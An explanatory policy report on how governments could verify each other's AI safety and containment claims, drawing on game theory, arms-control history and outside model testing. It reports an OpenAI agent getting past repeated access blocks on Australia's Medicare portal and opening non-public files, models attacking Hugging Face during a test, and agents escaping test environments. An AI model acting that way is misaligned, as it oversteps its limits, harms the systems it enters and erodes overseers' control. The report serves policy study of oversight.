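# Verifying National AI Safety Claims for International Incident Coordination

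## What a national AI safety claim says and what checking it involves

A national AI safety claim is a government's statement about the safety or control of AI developed or used under its authority. Governments make such claims in laws, speeches and summit declarations, and more hurriedly after something goes wrong. Verification means checking a claim with evidence that the claimant does not fully control. It has become a practical concern because AI systems run by a company in one country have broken into computers in another, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

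Suppose one government tells another that an AI agent has escaped from a test environment, reached computers outside it, and is now contained. What can the receiving government know?

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, for instance by searching websites and running code. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a test environment is a set of computers that the testers mean to keep separate from the outside world.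 Compute is the computing power used to train or run models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists compute, data and algorithms as basic inputs to AI, and describes compute as the easiest of the three to control because chips are physical objects.

The receiving government knows that the message arrived and who sent it. It can search its own networks, much more effectively if the sender supplies times and addresses. Nearly all the other evidence, including the logs, the weights and the operators' instructions to the agent, is on machines in the other country. So the message would read the same if it were true, if the officials who sent it were sincere but mistaken, if they had left out half the damage, or if the "escape" had been a deliberate intrusion. Attribution means establishing which system, operator and country an incident came from,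 and whether anyone intended it, and a one-paragraph notification does not establish any of these.

Similar events have happened. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that a combination of its models had attacked Hugging Face, another technology company, during an internal test, as SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* recounts. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, during a research task rather than a test. The *Government of Australia* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reports that the agent was looking into public spending on medicines, got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it also opened non-public files.

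Australia knew little about the incident, even though it was the victim and part of the evidence was on its own server. The company took months to disclose the incident, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in September, he could say only that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The next day, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were possibly compromised too. A government that had only a foreign ministry's message would start with even less information.

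### Five kinds of claim

"The agent is contained" is a claim about an event. Governments also make claims about rules and institutions, developers' practices, how models behave and how people use them. The evidence for each kind of claim differs so much that it is useful to identify which kind an official statement is making.

Claims about rules and institutions are the easiest to start checking. If a government states that its law obliges developers to test their models, or that an agency can block a release, outsiders can usually read the law. But Harack and colleagues point out that a state can share its legal code, and even its enforcement record, and still have great difficulty showing that it is not secretly acting contrary to its own rules.

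A claim about developers' practices describes what companies and state laboratories do, rather than what the law requires of them. It may cover whether they ran the tests, who can copy the weights, and how long they keep logs. The evidence is in the developer's files. If the developer is a private company, the government may only be repeating what the company told it, with little direct knowledge of the company's practices.

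Anyone who can run a model can test claims about its behaviour, such as that it refuses to help build a weapon or stops when told to. The results cover only the version tested and the situations the testers thought to try.

Experiments on a model cannot verify a claim about how a state uses it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as a case of rivals acting together on a risk that neither can manage alone. Whether either side keeps the agreement depends on procedures inside its military command, which no model evaluation would reveal.

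Claims about events concern what happened, through whose system, and whether it is over. They are the most urgent, and their evidence is the quickest to disappear, because engineers trying to end an incident may restart machines and overwrite logs.

Officials can switch between these kinds of claims without saying anything false. For example, if a ministry is asked about last Tuesday's intrusion and responds by describing its AI law, it has made a claim about rules and given the other side no information about the intrusion.

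### Transparency, trustworthiness and verifiability

Calls for openness about AI tend to conflate transparency, trustworthiness and verifiability, though one can be present without the others. Transparency is how much relevant information about a system or institution outsiders can obtain and understand. Trustworthiness is whether the system or institution does what its spokespeople claim, regardless of what outsiders believe. Verifiability is whether an outsider could determine, with acceptable effort and expense, if a claim is true.

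A safety claim can be transparent, trustworthy or verifiable without being the other two. A government that publishes two thousand pages of readable evaluation results is being transparent, but the results are neither trustworthy nor verifiable if its staff chose the flattering ones and nobody abroad can rerun them. If a defence ministry truthfully says that a human approves every risky action at a secret military laboratory, the ministry is trustworthy on this point, but outsiders cannot verify it. A developer might release a model's weights, disclose nothing about how it trained or tested the model, and falsely announce that the model never helps with hacking. That claim is still verifiable, because any competent researcher with the hardware can download the model and test it.

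The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for two decades that public debate focuses on trust when it should focus on trustworthiness. In an interview, Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, she described trust as a response and said it matters more whether the other party deserves it. The aim is therefore well-placed trust and mistrust. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernard Madoff, who defrauded investors of billions of dollars over almost two decades. Trusting him more would not have helped any of them. Likewise, believing every incident message it receives leaves a government no better placed than believing none.

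O'Neill judges trustworthiness by honesty, competence and reliability in both. Discussions of rival states tend to overlook competence. In the opening case, the officials may be entirely honest, but the agent may still be at large because their technicians missed a copy. O'Neill also insists that trustworthiness be judged on particular matters. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) remarks that one may trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Similarly, a government may be believable about which laws are in force but unreliable about what its military laboratories are running. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill treats it as a deep difficulty that the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness, since it does not work if anyone can spot it.

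O'Neill argues that publication ends secrecy but not necessarily deception. People who know their words will become public may shade them, and reports become bland. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* takes up that point and describes trust and transparency as deeply in tension. Disclosed material helps readers only if they can assess it, which for O'Neill means tracing a specific statement to a specific source and checking that source. Her medical example is the consent form that patients sign but cannot understand. A safety report full of test scores that a foreign ministry cannot reproduce has much the same problem.

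O'Neill had British hospitals, schools and banks in mind, and her argument applies to some states better than others. Obscure language is less of an obstacle to a large rival power, which has engineers and intelligence services, than to a patient, but a small state without AI specialists is not so far from the patient's situation. Her empirical evidence is also weaker than her reasoning. In the 2009 lecture she emphasizes decades in which accountability grew and trust declined, but in the 2002 lectures she doubts that trust has declined, and the 2017 briefing reports that the polls have changed little. O'Neill and Bardrick also grant that publication gives institutions some incentive to meet the standards expected of them. Her point that recipients must rely on the sender when they cannot test the information still applies to national claims, because it does not depend on polls.

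Checking does not remove that reliance either. O'Neill notes that auditors and police must themselves be trustworthy. Anyone who accepts an inspector's finding is trusting the inspector instead of the government, which is an improvement when there are better grounds for believing the inspector.

### Why "no such system exists" is hard to check

Harack and colleagues call the party that makes a claim the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. A state acting as Prover can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To show that it lacks the capability, or that no team in the country is working on it, the state must account for every place where the capability or the work might be, and persuade the Verifier that the list of places is complete.

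Many reassuring statements are implicitly negative claims. "We test all our frontier models" means that no frontier model is untested. "Contained" means that no copy of the agent is running on a machine that nobody has examined. In the Australian case, it would also have to mean that nothing harmful remained among the files the agent wrote to the server. Albanese's sentence about personal information was another negative claim, and he was right to qualify it with "at this stage". A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but a hundred clean inspections don't prove it, because there could still be a problem at a site nobody has inspected.

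Harack and colleagues describe how practitioners cope with the difficulty of ruling out secret projects. Inspectors start with the state's declared list of sites and projects, which gives them specific claims to check. In parallel, they and their governments look for omissions and inconsistencies in the list, and the prospect of discovery discourages cheating. Inspectors can also track any input that exists in a known, finite amount. If a country has 1,000,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for the work of 950,000, they can't rule out a secret project, but they know it has at most 50,000 chips to run on. Harack and colleagues note that this limit doesn't hold if the country also makes chips in secret.

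The accounting works better for a large hidden training project than for a runaway agent, because a copy of the agent could be running in a third country on rented or hijacked machines that no declaration covers.

### Who is checking, and what they can reach

Rival states rely first on what Harack and colleagues call unilateral verification, which includes satellite images, intelligence operations and other methods that don't require consent. These methods can reveal the broad outline of a country's investment in computing and electricity, but they don't reliably reveal what the computers are doing. Checking that requires the Prover's cooperation. A government may refuse a rival for a legitimate reason, because access good enough to verify a claim may also expose secrets (the transparency-security trade-off).

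Allies get more to examine, but only when they work jointly. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on aims and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do something together. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed, was coordination and gave the signatories only a text. The American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate models, collaborated on a joint testing exercise that gave each partner something to examine.

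A government whose citizens suffer harm can make demands of a company that operates on its territory, but its powers stop at the border. When Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale, Indonesia banned it and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* notes that neither could compel action outside its own country.

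International bodies have only the access their members grant, which for AI is very little. After the February 2026 AI summit in India, Just Security found no credible mechanisms for verifying claims about capabilities, training runs or safety measures. But Harack and colleagues hold that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement today, and that rules for computation in data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. These judgements are compatible because Harack and colleagues are describing what states could build, not what is already in place.

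Independent researchers can test any model that the public can use or download, and can collect reports of incidents. These researchers are often the only outsiders not backed by a government. They have no access to unreleased models or military systems unless they are invited.

### One claim taken apart

A government might claim that "our frontier models are under effective human control". Leaders like such phrases. At the Washington summit in September 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Xi's remark is about what ought to happen, so it can't be verified, whereas the government's claim is about what is already true, so a recipient can ask what would have to be true for it to hold.

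The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations that use AI agents to set approval points for higher-risk actions and explicit limits on autonomy, to monitor and log what agents do, and to keep the means to halt them and reverse their actions. This technical guidance is a starting point, but it covers a single organisation and its own agents. A government making a safety claim for a whole country is also asserting that it knows which models exist and who holds them.

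| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The government knows of every frontier model in the country and where its weights are | A register that agrees with outside estimates of chips and electricity use | A capable model or large data centre missing from the register |
| Named people have the authority to approve risky actions and order a halt | Legal texts, together with records of actual refusals and halts | Risky actions that nobody with authority approved |
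| Operators can see what the models are doing | Complete logs; alarms that sound when inspectors stage a forbidden action | Operators who learn of an intrusion from its victim |
| Operators can stop a model and undo its actions | Unannounced, timed drills in front of outsiders | Copies or processes that keep running after the order to halt |
| The models stay within their limits, including when nobody is testing them | Outside evaluations of the version in use; a clean record under close monitoring | A confirmed case of a model getting round a block or concealing what it did |
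| Nobody outside the responsible organisation can run a copy | Security audits; failed break-ins by hired testers | Weights in the hands of a thief, or published for download |

The sub-claims about the register, the models' limits and stray copies are negative claims, so evidence for them builds up slowly, and a single counterexample can quickly disprove them. The sub-claim about authority is the easiest to document but proves the least, since a person may have full legal power to stop a system without a working way to do it. For an open-weight model, the sub-claim about stray copies is false from the day of release, although outsiders can test that model's behaviour more freely than that of other models.

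If the US government had made this claim about American models in mid-2026, the Medicare intrusion would have counted against it, because an agent that gets past repeated access blocks is not staying within its limits. The months of silence could mean that OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion, which would be evidence against the operators' ability to see what their models do. OpenAI could also have noticed at once but been slow to disclose it, in which case its monitoring may have been fine but its candour would be in doubt. An outsider would need the company's internal records to tell which happened.

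"Effective" also needs a numerical threshold, such as a halt within a minute or within a day, before anyone can check it. Without one, a government can describe almost any drill as a success.

The whole claim is true only if all six sub-claims are true. If an outsider is 90 per cent confident of each, and the sub-claims are independent, the confidence that all six hold is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. They are unlikely to be independent, since an organisation with poor logs probably has poor security as well, and without that assumption the figure could lie anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. If confidence is 95 per cent for five sub-claims and 50 per cent for the sixth, again assuming independence, the total is about 39 per cent. Perfect proof of one of the strong five raises the total to only 41 per cent, while raising the doubtful one to 80 per cent brings it to 62. A government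 that wants to be believed should therefore offer evidence on the sub-claim that others doubt, even when other evidence, such as a copy of the law, is easier to provide.

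## Why a government's word tells others little unless it can be checked

A government can say "our agent is contained" as easily when it is false as when it is true. Economists call such messages cheap talk, but they don't regard all of them as worthless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. It shows that messages can convey more when the two have more similar goals.

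*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant whose ability the employer can't observe. If she would be unhappy in a job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from it. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, because a job far beyond her would make her miserable, the employer can believe a vague claim but not an exact one.

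Governments reporting incidents are often in this intermediate position. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a government always wants others to think an incident is 0.1 less severe than it is. It can't credibly report an exact figure, because recipients would add 0.1 back, the government would anticipate this and subtract 0.2, and so on. But it can credibly call an incident "minor" or "serious" if everyone understands that "minor" means anything up to 0.7 and "serious" means anything above. Recipients who hear "minor" expect a severity of 0.35, and those who hear "serious" expect 0.85. A government with an incident of exactly 0.7 would like them to think 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the words. Below 0.7 it prefers "minor", and above 0.7 it prefers "serious", so it has no reason to misuse either word.

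The dividing line between "minor" and "serious" is at 0.5 plus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches 1, so every incident is called "minor" and others learn nothing from the word. Even with the smaller bias, "minor" covers more than twice as wide a range as "serious", so a government that admits an incident is serious conveys its severity more precisely than one that says it is minor.

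### What "contained" adds to a belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a biased message may tell others. Suppose a foreign ministry initially puts the chance that an incident is contained at 60 per cent. It also thinks the other government would announce "contained" 95 per cent of the time if that were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false, since officials want to calm their neighbours either way. The announcement should then raise the ministry's estimate only to about 61 per cent.

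Of 1,000 such incidents, 600 are contained and lead to 570 announcements of containment. The other 400 are not contained but still lead to 360 of these announcements. An announcement is therefore true in 570 cases out of 930, or about 61 per cent. The ministry has learned almost nothing from it, because 60 per cent of all the incidents were contained. Repeating the announcement at a press conference doesn't help, because a government willing to make a false announcement would also be willing to repeat it.

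In an independent check, outside engineers search the servers the agent used. The incident passes 95 per cent of the time if it is contained and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. About 542 of the 570 true announcements and 108 of the 360 false ones pass, so a pass raises the ministry's belief that the incident is contained to about 83 per cent. A fail lowers it to about 10 per cent. Passing the check would have raised the belief to about 83 per cent even if the government had said nothing.

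The result depends heavily on the check being independent. If the engineers see only logs the government selected, an uncontained incident might pass 80 per cent of the time, and a pass would then raise confidence that the incident is contained to only 65 per cent.

A government can also make its word more informative. If it announced "contained" in only 20 per cent of the cases where that was false, its announcement alone would raise belief to 88 per cent, more than the engineers' check does. But the ministry would need some reason to assume 20 per cent rather than 90, such as a history of statements that others had been able to check.

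### Signals that a liar would not copy

A government can try to make a message credible by accepting a loss, either in advance or later if it fails to follow through. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls the first approach sinking costs, for instance by mobilising troops, and the second tying hands, where leaders would suffer politically at home for not following through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to operate in every real case.

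According to *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a costly signal without some prior commitment has to be expensive enough to discourage imitation. Suppose that, whether or not its agent is contained, a government gains 10 units if others believe it is and loses 6 units by switching off a commercial model for a week. Both an honest and a dishonest government would accept that loss to be believed, so the shutdown doesn't show whether the agent is contained.

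Admitting inspectors, by contrast, would hurt a dishonest government more than an honest one. Either might lose 6 units through exposed secrets, but the dishonest government would also run a 70 per cent risk of being caught. If it would lose a further 20 units when caught, its expected loss is 20 units in total (6 plus 70 per cent of 20). Only the honest government would gain by inviting inspectors.

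Reporting an embarrassing failure before anyone else finds it can also be a costly signal. Governments rarely have a motive to invent their own failures, so others can usually believe the admission. It also gives them some reason to believe that government's later reassurances. However, a government could admit a small failure to draw attention away from a larger one.

A government could commit itself before any incident by passing a law that requires it to give logs to a named foreign body within three days. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* examines this sort of commitment for states that want to show resolve in a crisis. If laws or automated systems fix in advance how a state will signal, the signal no longer has to involve a sacrifice, and under some conditions the absence of a sacrifice indicates greater resolve. Something similar could hold for incidents. If monitoring software automatically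 notified other countries whenever an agent left its test environment, a notice could be informative without any sacrifice, and silence would be mildly reassuring. But other countries would have to verify that the software was running and that nobody could suppress its notices.

The government may also not control the evidence. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that private companies lead much of AI innovation and that their incentives may diverge from those of their home state. A minister who promises logs within three days may depend on a company that would prefer to withhold them. The brief recommends costly signals as a policy tool but warns that they can be noisy and create tensions between transparency, privacy and security.

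Economists have a separate theory for evidence that nobody can forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that the sender in that theory can withhold information but can't lie, whereas in cheap talk the sender can lie freely. If an honest government loses nothing by sharing unforgeable evidence, it will share it, so refusal looks like guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that other parties could presume that refusing to cooperate with verification indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That inference is sound only if an innocent government would have nothing to lose by cooperating.

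### Why an agreement can fail although both sides want it

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing United Nations inspectors. Most of the obstruction was at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. Inspections there risked exposing his security arrangements to the United States, which was then helping his domestic opponents and whose CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

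Coe and Vaynman explain such failures with a bargaining model. State B could secretly build weapons, and State A could respond by arming or attacking. Both would do better under a deal in which B holds back and A rewards it. In each round, B can pay a cost *k* to attempt the weapons and succeeds with probability *λ*. A success becomes obvious at once, while A detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the value that the deal makes available as a reward for B, and *G* what B gains by acquiring the weapons, compared with the punishment outcome. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B will comply if

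[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward B can expect to forfeit by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With *S* = 2, *G* = 8 and *k* = 0.2, A must detect at least 22 per cent of failed attempts if a programme succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the success rate doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to about 63 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

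There is also a maximum amount of access B can allow, because inspectors learn other things while they look for violations. The more B opens up, the better A would do in a conflict, and beyond some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The security requirement is that access stay below that point. If B can safely allow only enough access for A to detect half of its failed attempts, a deal is possible for the slower programme but not for the faster one, even though both states would prefer a deal in either case.

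Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however much B was tempted to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A could respond to cheating as quickly as it would have responded without a deal, and meanwhile both states would avoid the cost of an arms race. The obstacle to agreement is therefore the transparency-security trade-off, since distrust alone would not prevent a deal.

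The historical cases fit this account well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors to check. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. In 1987 the two countries agreed on narrower terms, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

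Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, so the cases show that the trade-off recurs in different settings, but not how often it is decisive. Their claim that the Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off is harder to accept, because the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam's government.

They identify three things that ease the trade-off. An impartial third party can inspect and report only whether a state is complying, though this fails if either side's spies infiltrate it, as reportedly happened in Iraq. Better sensors can reduce the need for inspectors, as satellites did in the Cold War. Open societies have fewer secrets for an inspector to discover. The missile factory example suggests that designing the inspection to answer a narrower question can also help.

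The secrets that checking an AI data centre could expose depend on how the centre is used. One that a company uses for customer service has commercial secrets, while one that an army uses may reveal military plans. Harack and colleagues give the example of chip locations, which would help a verifier find undeclared chips but would also help an enemy choose targets. They argue that a method that shows compliance and reveals nothing else might avoid this trade-off, which is the aim of privacy-preserving monitoring.

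During an incident, a complete log is the best evidence that an agent is contained, but releasing it may also reveal how the agent broke in, which other systems have the same weakness and how capable the developer's unreleased models are. A government that withholds the log could therefore be hiding a continuing intrusion or protecting others who run the same unpatched software.

### How much inspection is enough to deter a false claim

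Even a state that accepts inspections may cheat if they are rare or ineffective. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when it arose in arms control. In the basic version, a government gains *b* if it makes a false claim undetected and loses *c* if it is caught. Inspectors check with probability *p*, and a check detects a false claim with probability *d*.

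The chance of detection is *pd*, so the expected payoff from a false claim is (1 − *pd*)*b* − *pdc*. Honesty pays zero. The government therefore has no incentive to lie if

*pd* ≥ *b* / (*b* + *c*)

If *b* is 1, *c* is 4 and *d* is 0.5, then *pd* must be at least 0.2, so inspectors must check at least 40 per cent of claims. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition using the probability that a violation goes undetected.

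More inspections can't always make up for weak penalties or poor methods. If the loss from being caught falls from 4 to 1, inspectors must check every claim, and if it falls any further, even that is not enough. With the original penalty but a detection rate of 15 per cent, even checking every claim won't deter a false one. Harack and colleagues observe that victims often can't reliably attribute cyberattacks, so the threat of punishment is weak, which helps to explain why such attacks are common while wars between states are rare. Intrusions by AI agents have the same problem, because a victim who can't establish whose agent it was can hardly punish anyone for lying about it.

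Inspectors can also accuse honest governments by mistake. Suppose that checking a true claim produces a false accusation with probability *a*, and that a falsely accused government loses *f*. Inspection then lowers the expected payoff from honesty too, and the minimum inspection probability becomes *b* / [*d*(*b* + *c*) − *af*]. With the earlier numbers, a 30 per cent rate of false accusations and a loss of 3 units from each would raise the minimum from 40 to about 63 per cent.

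Avenhaus shows that if every state complied, an inspector harmed by false alarms would prefer to stop inspecting, and cheating would become worthwhile again. The inspector can solve this by credibly announcing in advance how strict the tests will be and keeping to that standard. An incident agreement would therefore do better with inspections at a fixed rate and standard than with ones that governments negotiate after each event.

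Deterrence has no effect on officials who sincerely believe a false claim, though the same inspections can reveal their mistake.

### Why governments hide incidents, and why they report them

For a real incident, the inspection game's *b* includes several things a government would like to avoid. Voters may blame ministers for poor supervision. Foreign victims may demand compensation, and the company responsible may press the government to stay quiet to avoid such claims. The incident may also reveal a capability, because a rival that learns an agent broke into a well-defended network also learns that the agent's owner can do this deliberately. Governments have stayed quiet for such reasons before, as the Soviet government did in the first days after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

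A government also has reasons to disclose a failure. If the failure is spreading, foreign help may be the quickest way to stop it, and the agent may return to attack systems at home. The government may also fear that the victim will mistake an accident for an attack. Wallin and Reddie (2023) recall in *Time to Act* that an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022. India called it an accident, but it raised fears that Pakistan would respond in kind. Later that year, a missile of uncertain origin exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów, raising fears that NATO might be at war. Wallin and Reddie argue that AI may make such close calls more common, and that incident reports could help to defuse them by giving states a quick and reliable signal of a malfunction.

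A quick report can still be unreliable. India's statement that the launch was an accident was weak evidence on its own, because India would have said the same about a deliberate launch if it wanted to avoid retaliation. Pakistan probably learned more from the missile's landing in a sparsely populated area without casualties. A network intrusion may offer no such clue, since an agent that escaped can leave the same traces as one that somebody sent.

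A government has less reason to hide an incident if it thinks the victim is likely to discover it. When it expects the victim to identify the source within days, it gains little from concealment, and an early report may earn some goodwill. Governments are therefore least likely to report the incidents that victims would have the most trouble detecting themselves.

A false denial can do more damage than silence. If a government falsely says that an agent isn't from its country, the victim may blame a third country and retaliate against it.

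Because real emergencies are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make a government's warnings much less reliable. Imagine 1,000 suspicious events, of which 50 are failures that will spread abroad. If a government sends warnings about 45 of the failures and 19 of the 950 harmless events (2 per cent), about 70 per cent of its warnings are right. If it sends warnings about 10 per cent of the harmless events instead, only about 32 per cent are right, and recipients may begin to ignore them. Punishing officials for false alarms would reduce false alarms, but it would also encourage officials to wait until they were certain, by which time the failure might have spread.

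### When a bare warning deserves belief

Shared danger might make a government's word easier to trust, since neither country has an obvious reason to lie about an uncontrolled agent that threatens both. Cheap-talk theory partly supports this view. In the extreme cases described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender and receiver with common interests can communicate everything, while those with directly opposed interests can communicate nothing useful. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that extreme threats can push rivals to cooperate relatively quickly, but they add that states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance.

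Farrell and Rabin offer a more exact test. They call a message self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Rivals that face the same danger can still send each other messages that fail this test.

| Message | Does the sender want belief if it is true? | Does the sender want belief if it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent is spreading. Search your networks for these addresses." | Yes, if the sender needs help to stop it | Usually not, since the sender takes the blame for nothing |
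| "The agent is contained." | Yes | Yes |
| "It was an accident." | Yes | Yes, if the sender fears retaliation |
| "Shut down your data centres until we have fixed this." | Yes | Often, if the sender gains while a rival's machines are idle |

Shared danger therefore makes some warnings credible, particularly when the sender admits fault, would itself suffer from the spread, and asks for steps that would bring it no advantage if the warning were false. It adds much less credibility to reassurances, because a government has as much reason to say the agent is contained during a shared emergency as at any other time, and perhaps more if it fears that others will strike the data centre where the agent is running.

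Even a self-signalling warning can fail, because the officials who send it may be sincere but mistaken, or the receiver may have stopped listening. Farrell and Rabin point out that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to choose words carefully, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. They consider this absurd between people who share a language and an interest in being understood, but it is a more realistic danger between two governments that have spent years dismissing each other's statements.

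Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies today, and that "maybe" they could with five years of serious effort. For now, a government that wants others to act on its warning can include details they can check on their own machines.

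## Testing a country's models and developers from outside

When a government makes a claim about models that its companies sell or give away, outsiders can often check it by testing the models themselves. How much they can learn depends on their access. Anyone can read what a developer publishes, and most people can send questions to a public model. If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can run the model on their own computers. Developers let a few testers examine a model before release, and let even fewer see confidential records or interview staff.

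### Reading what developers publish

Published documents can show whether a developer disclosed a safety test, which model it covered, and whether the results came out before the model did. They can't show whether the developer ran the test properly or left out worse results.

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of those, about 1 per cent of all releases, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

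If the Chinese government claimed that its developers publish safety results before launch, this count would refute it. If it claimed only that they test before launch, the count would be weak evidence either way, because companies may test privately. They may withhold results that are embarrassing or would help attackers, or not publish because nobody requires it. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so many of the 857 were probably minor variants that a developer wouldn't think worth a separate report.

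Organisations other than the developers also do some of the testing in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, invited companies to submit models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An outsider can confirm that a certificate exists, but its value depends on what CAICT tested. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that CAICT's safety benchmark covered subjects such as "Appeal for power" in April 2024, while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to present false statements as fact. CAICT may have dropped the other tests or kept running them without publishing the results.

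Nobody appears to have counted American and European releases in the same way, so the 3.6 per cent can't be used to rank countries. The closest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which lists the tests that eight developers reported for one leading model each. Five of the developers are American, three are Chinese and none is European. Developers usually document their leading models best, so the same company would look better in this comparison than in a count of all its releases.

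The institute's entry for Anthropic also shows how little a published result may cover. Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, which is good practice. But its tests for biological and chemical dangers focused on biology, and neither Anthropic nor any outside evaluator tested for chemical risk. This release would still have a matched result in a count like SemiAnalysis's.

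### Querying a public model

Querying a model is enough to test claims about what ordinary users can get from it, such as a claim that it refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen. Testers can also give a model tools and place it in a staged situation. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses escape scenarios to examine whether frontier models try to replicate themselves.

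A product on a developer's servers may include separate filters that screen the model's questions and answers, and the developer may change either the model or the filters without notice. The developer can also see who is asking. An outsider who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it, or what the model would do for someone who can switch the filter off, such as the developer's own staff or a military customer.

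Outsiders may not be able to query the most capable closed models at all. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders because of its skill at building cyberattacks (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). That may well have been the safer choice, but it also prevented most foreign governments from checking anything Anthropic or American officials said about the model.

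### Running downloaded weights

Testers who have a model's weights can repeat an experiment as often as they like, retrain the model and examine its internal activity. The developer can't watch them or quietly substitute another version. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight while most leading American ones are closed, so outsiders can test many Chinese models more deeply than their American rivals, even though Chinese developers publish few safety results.

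The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

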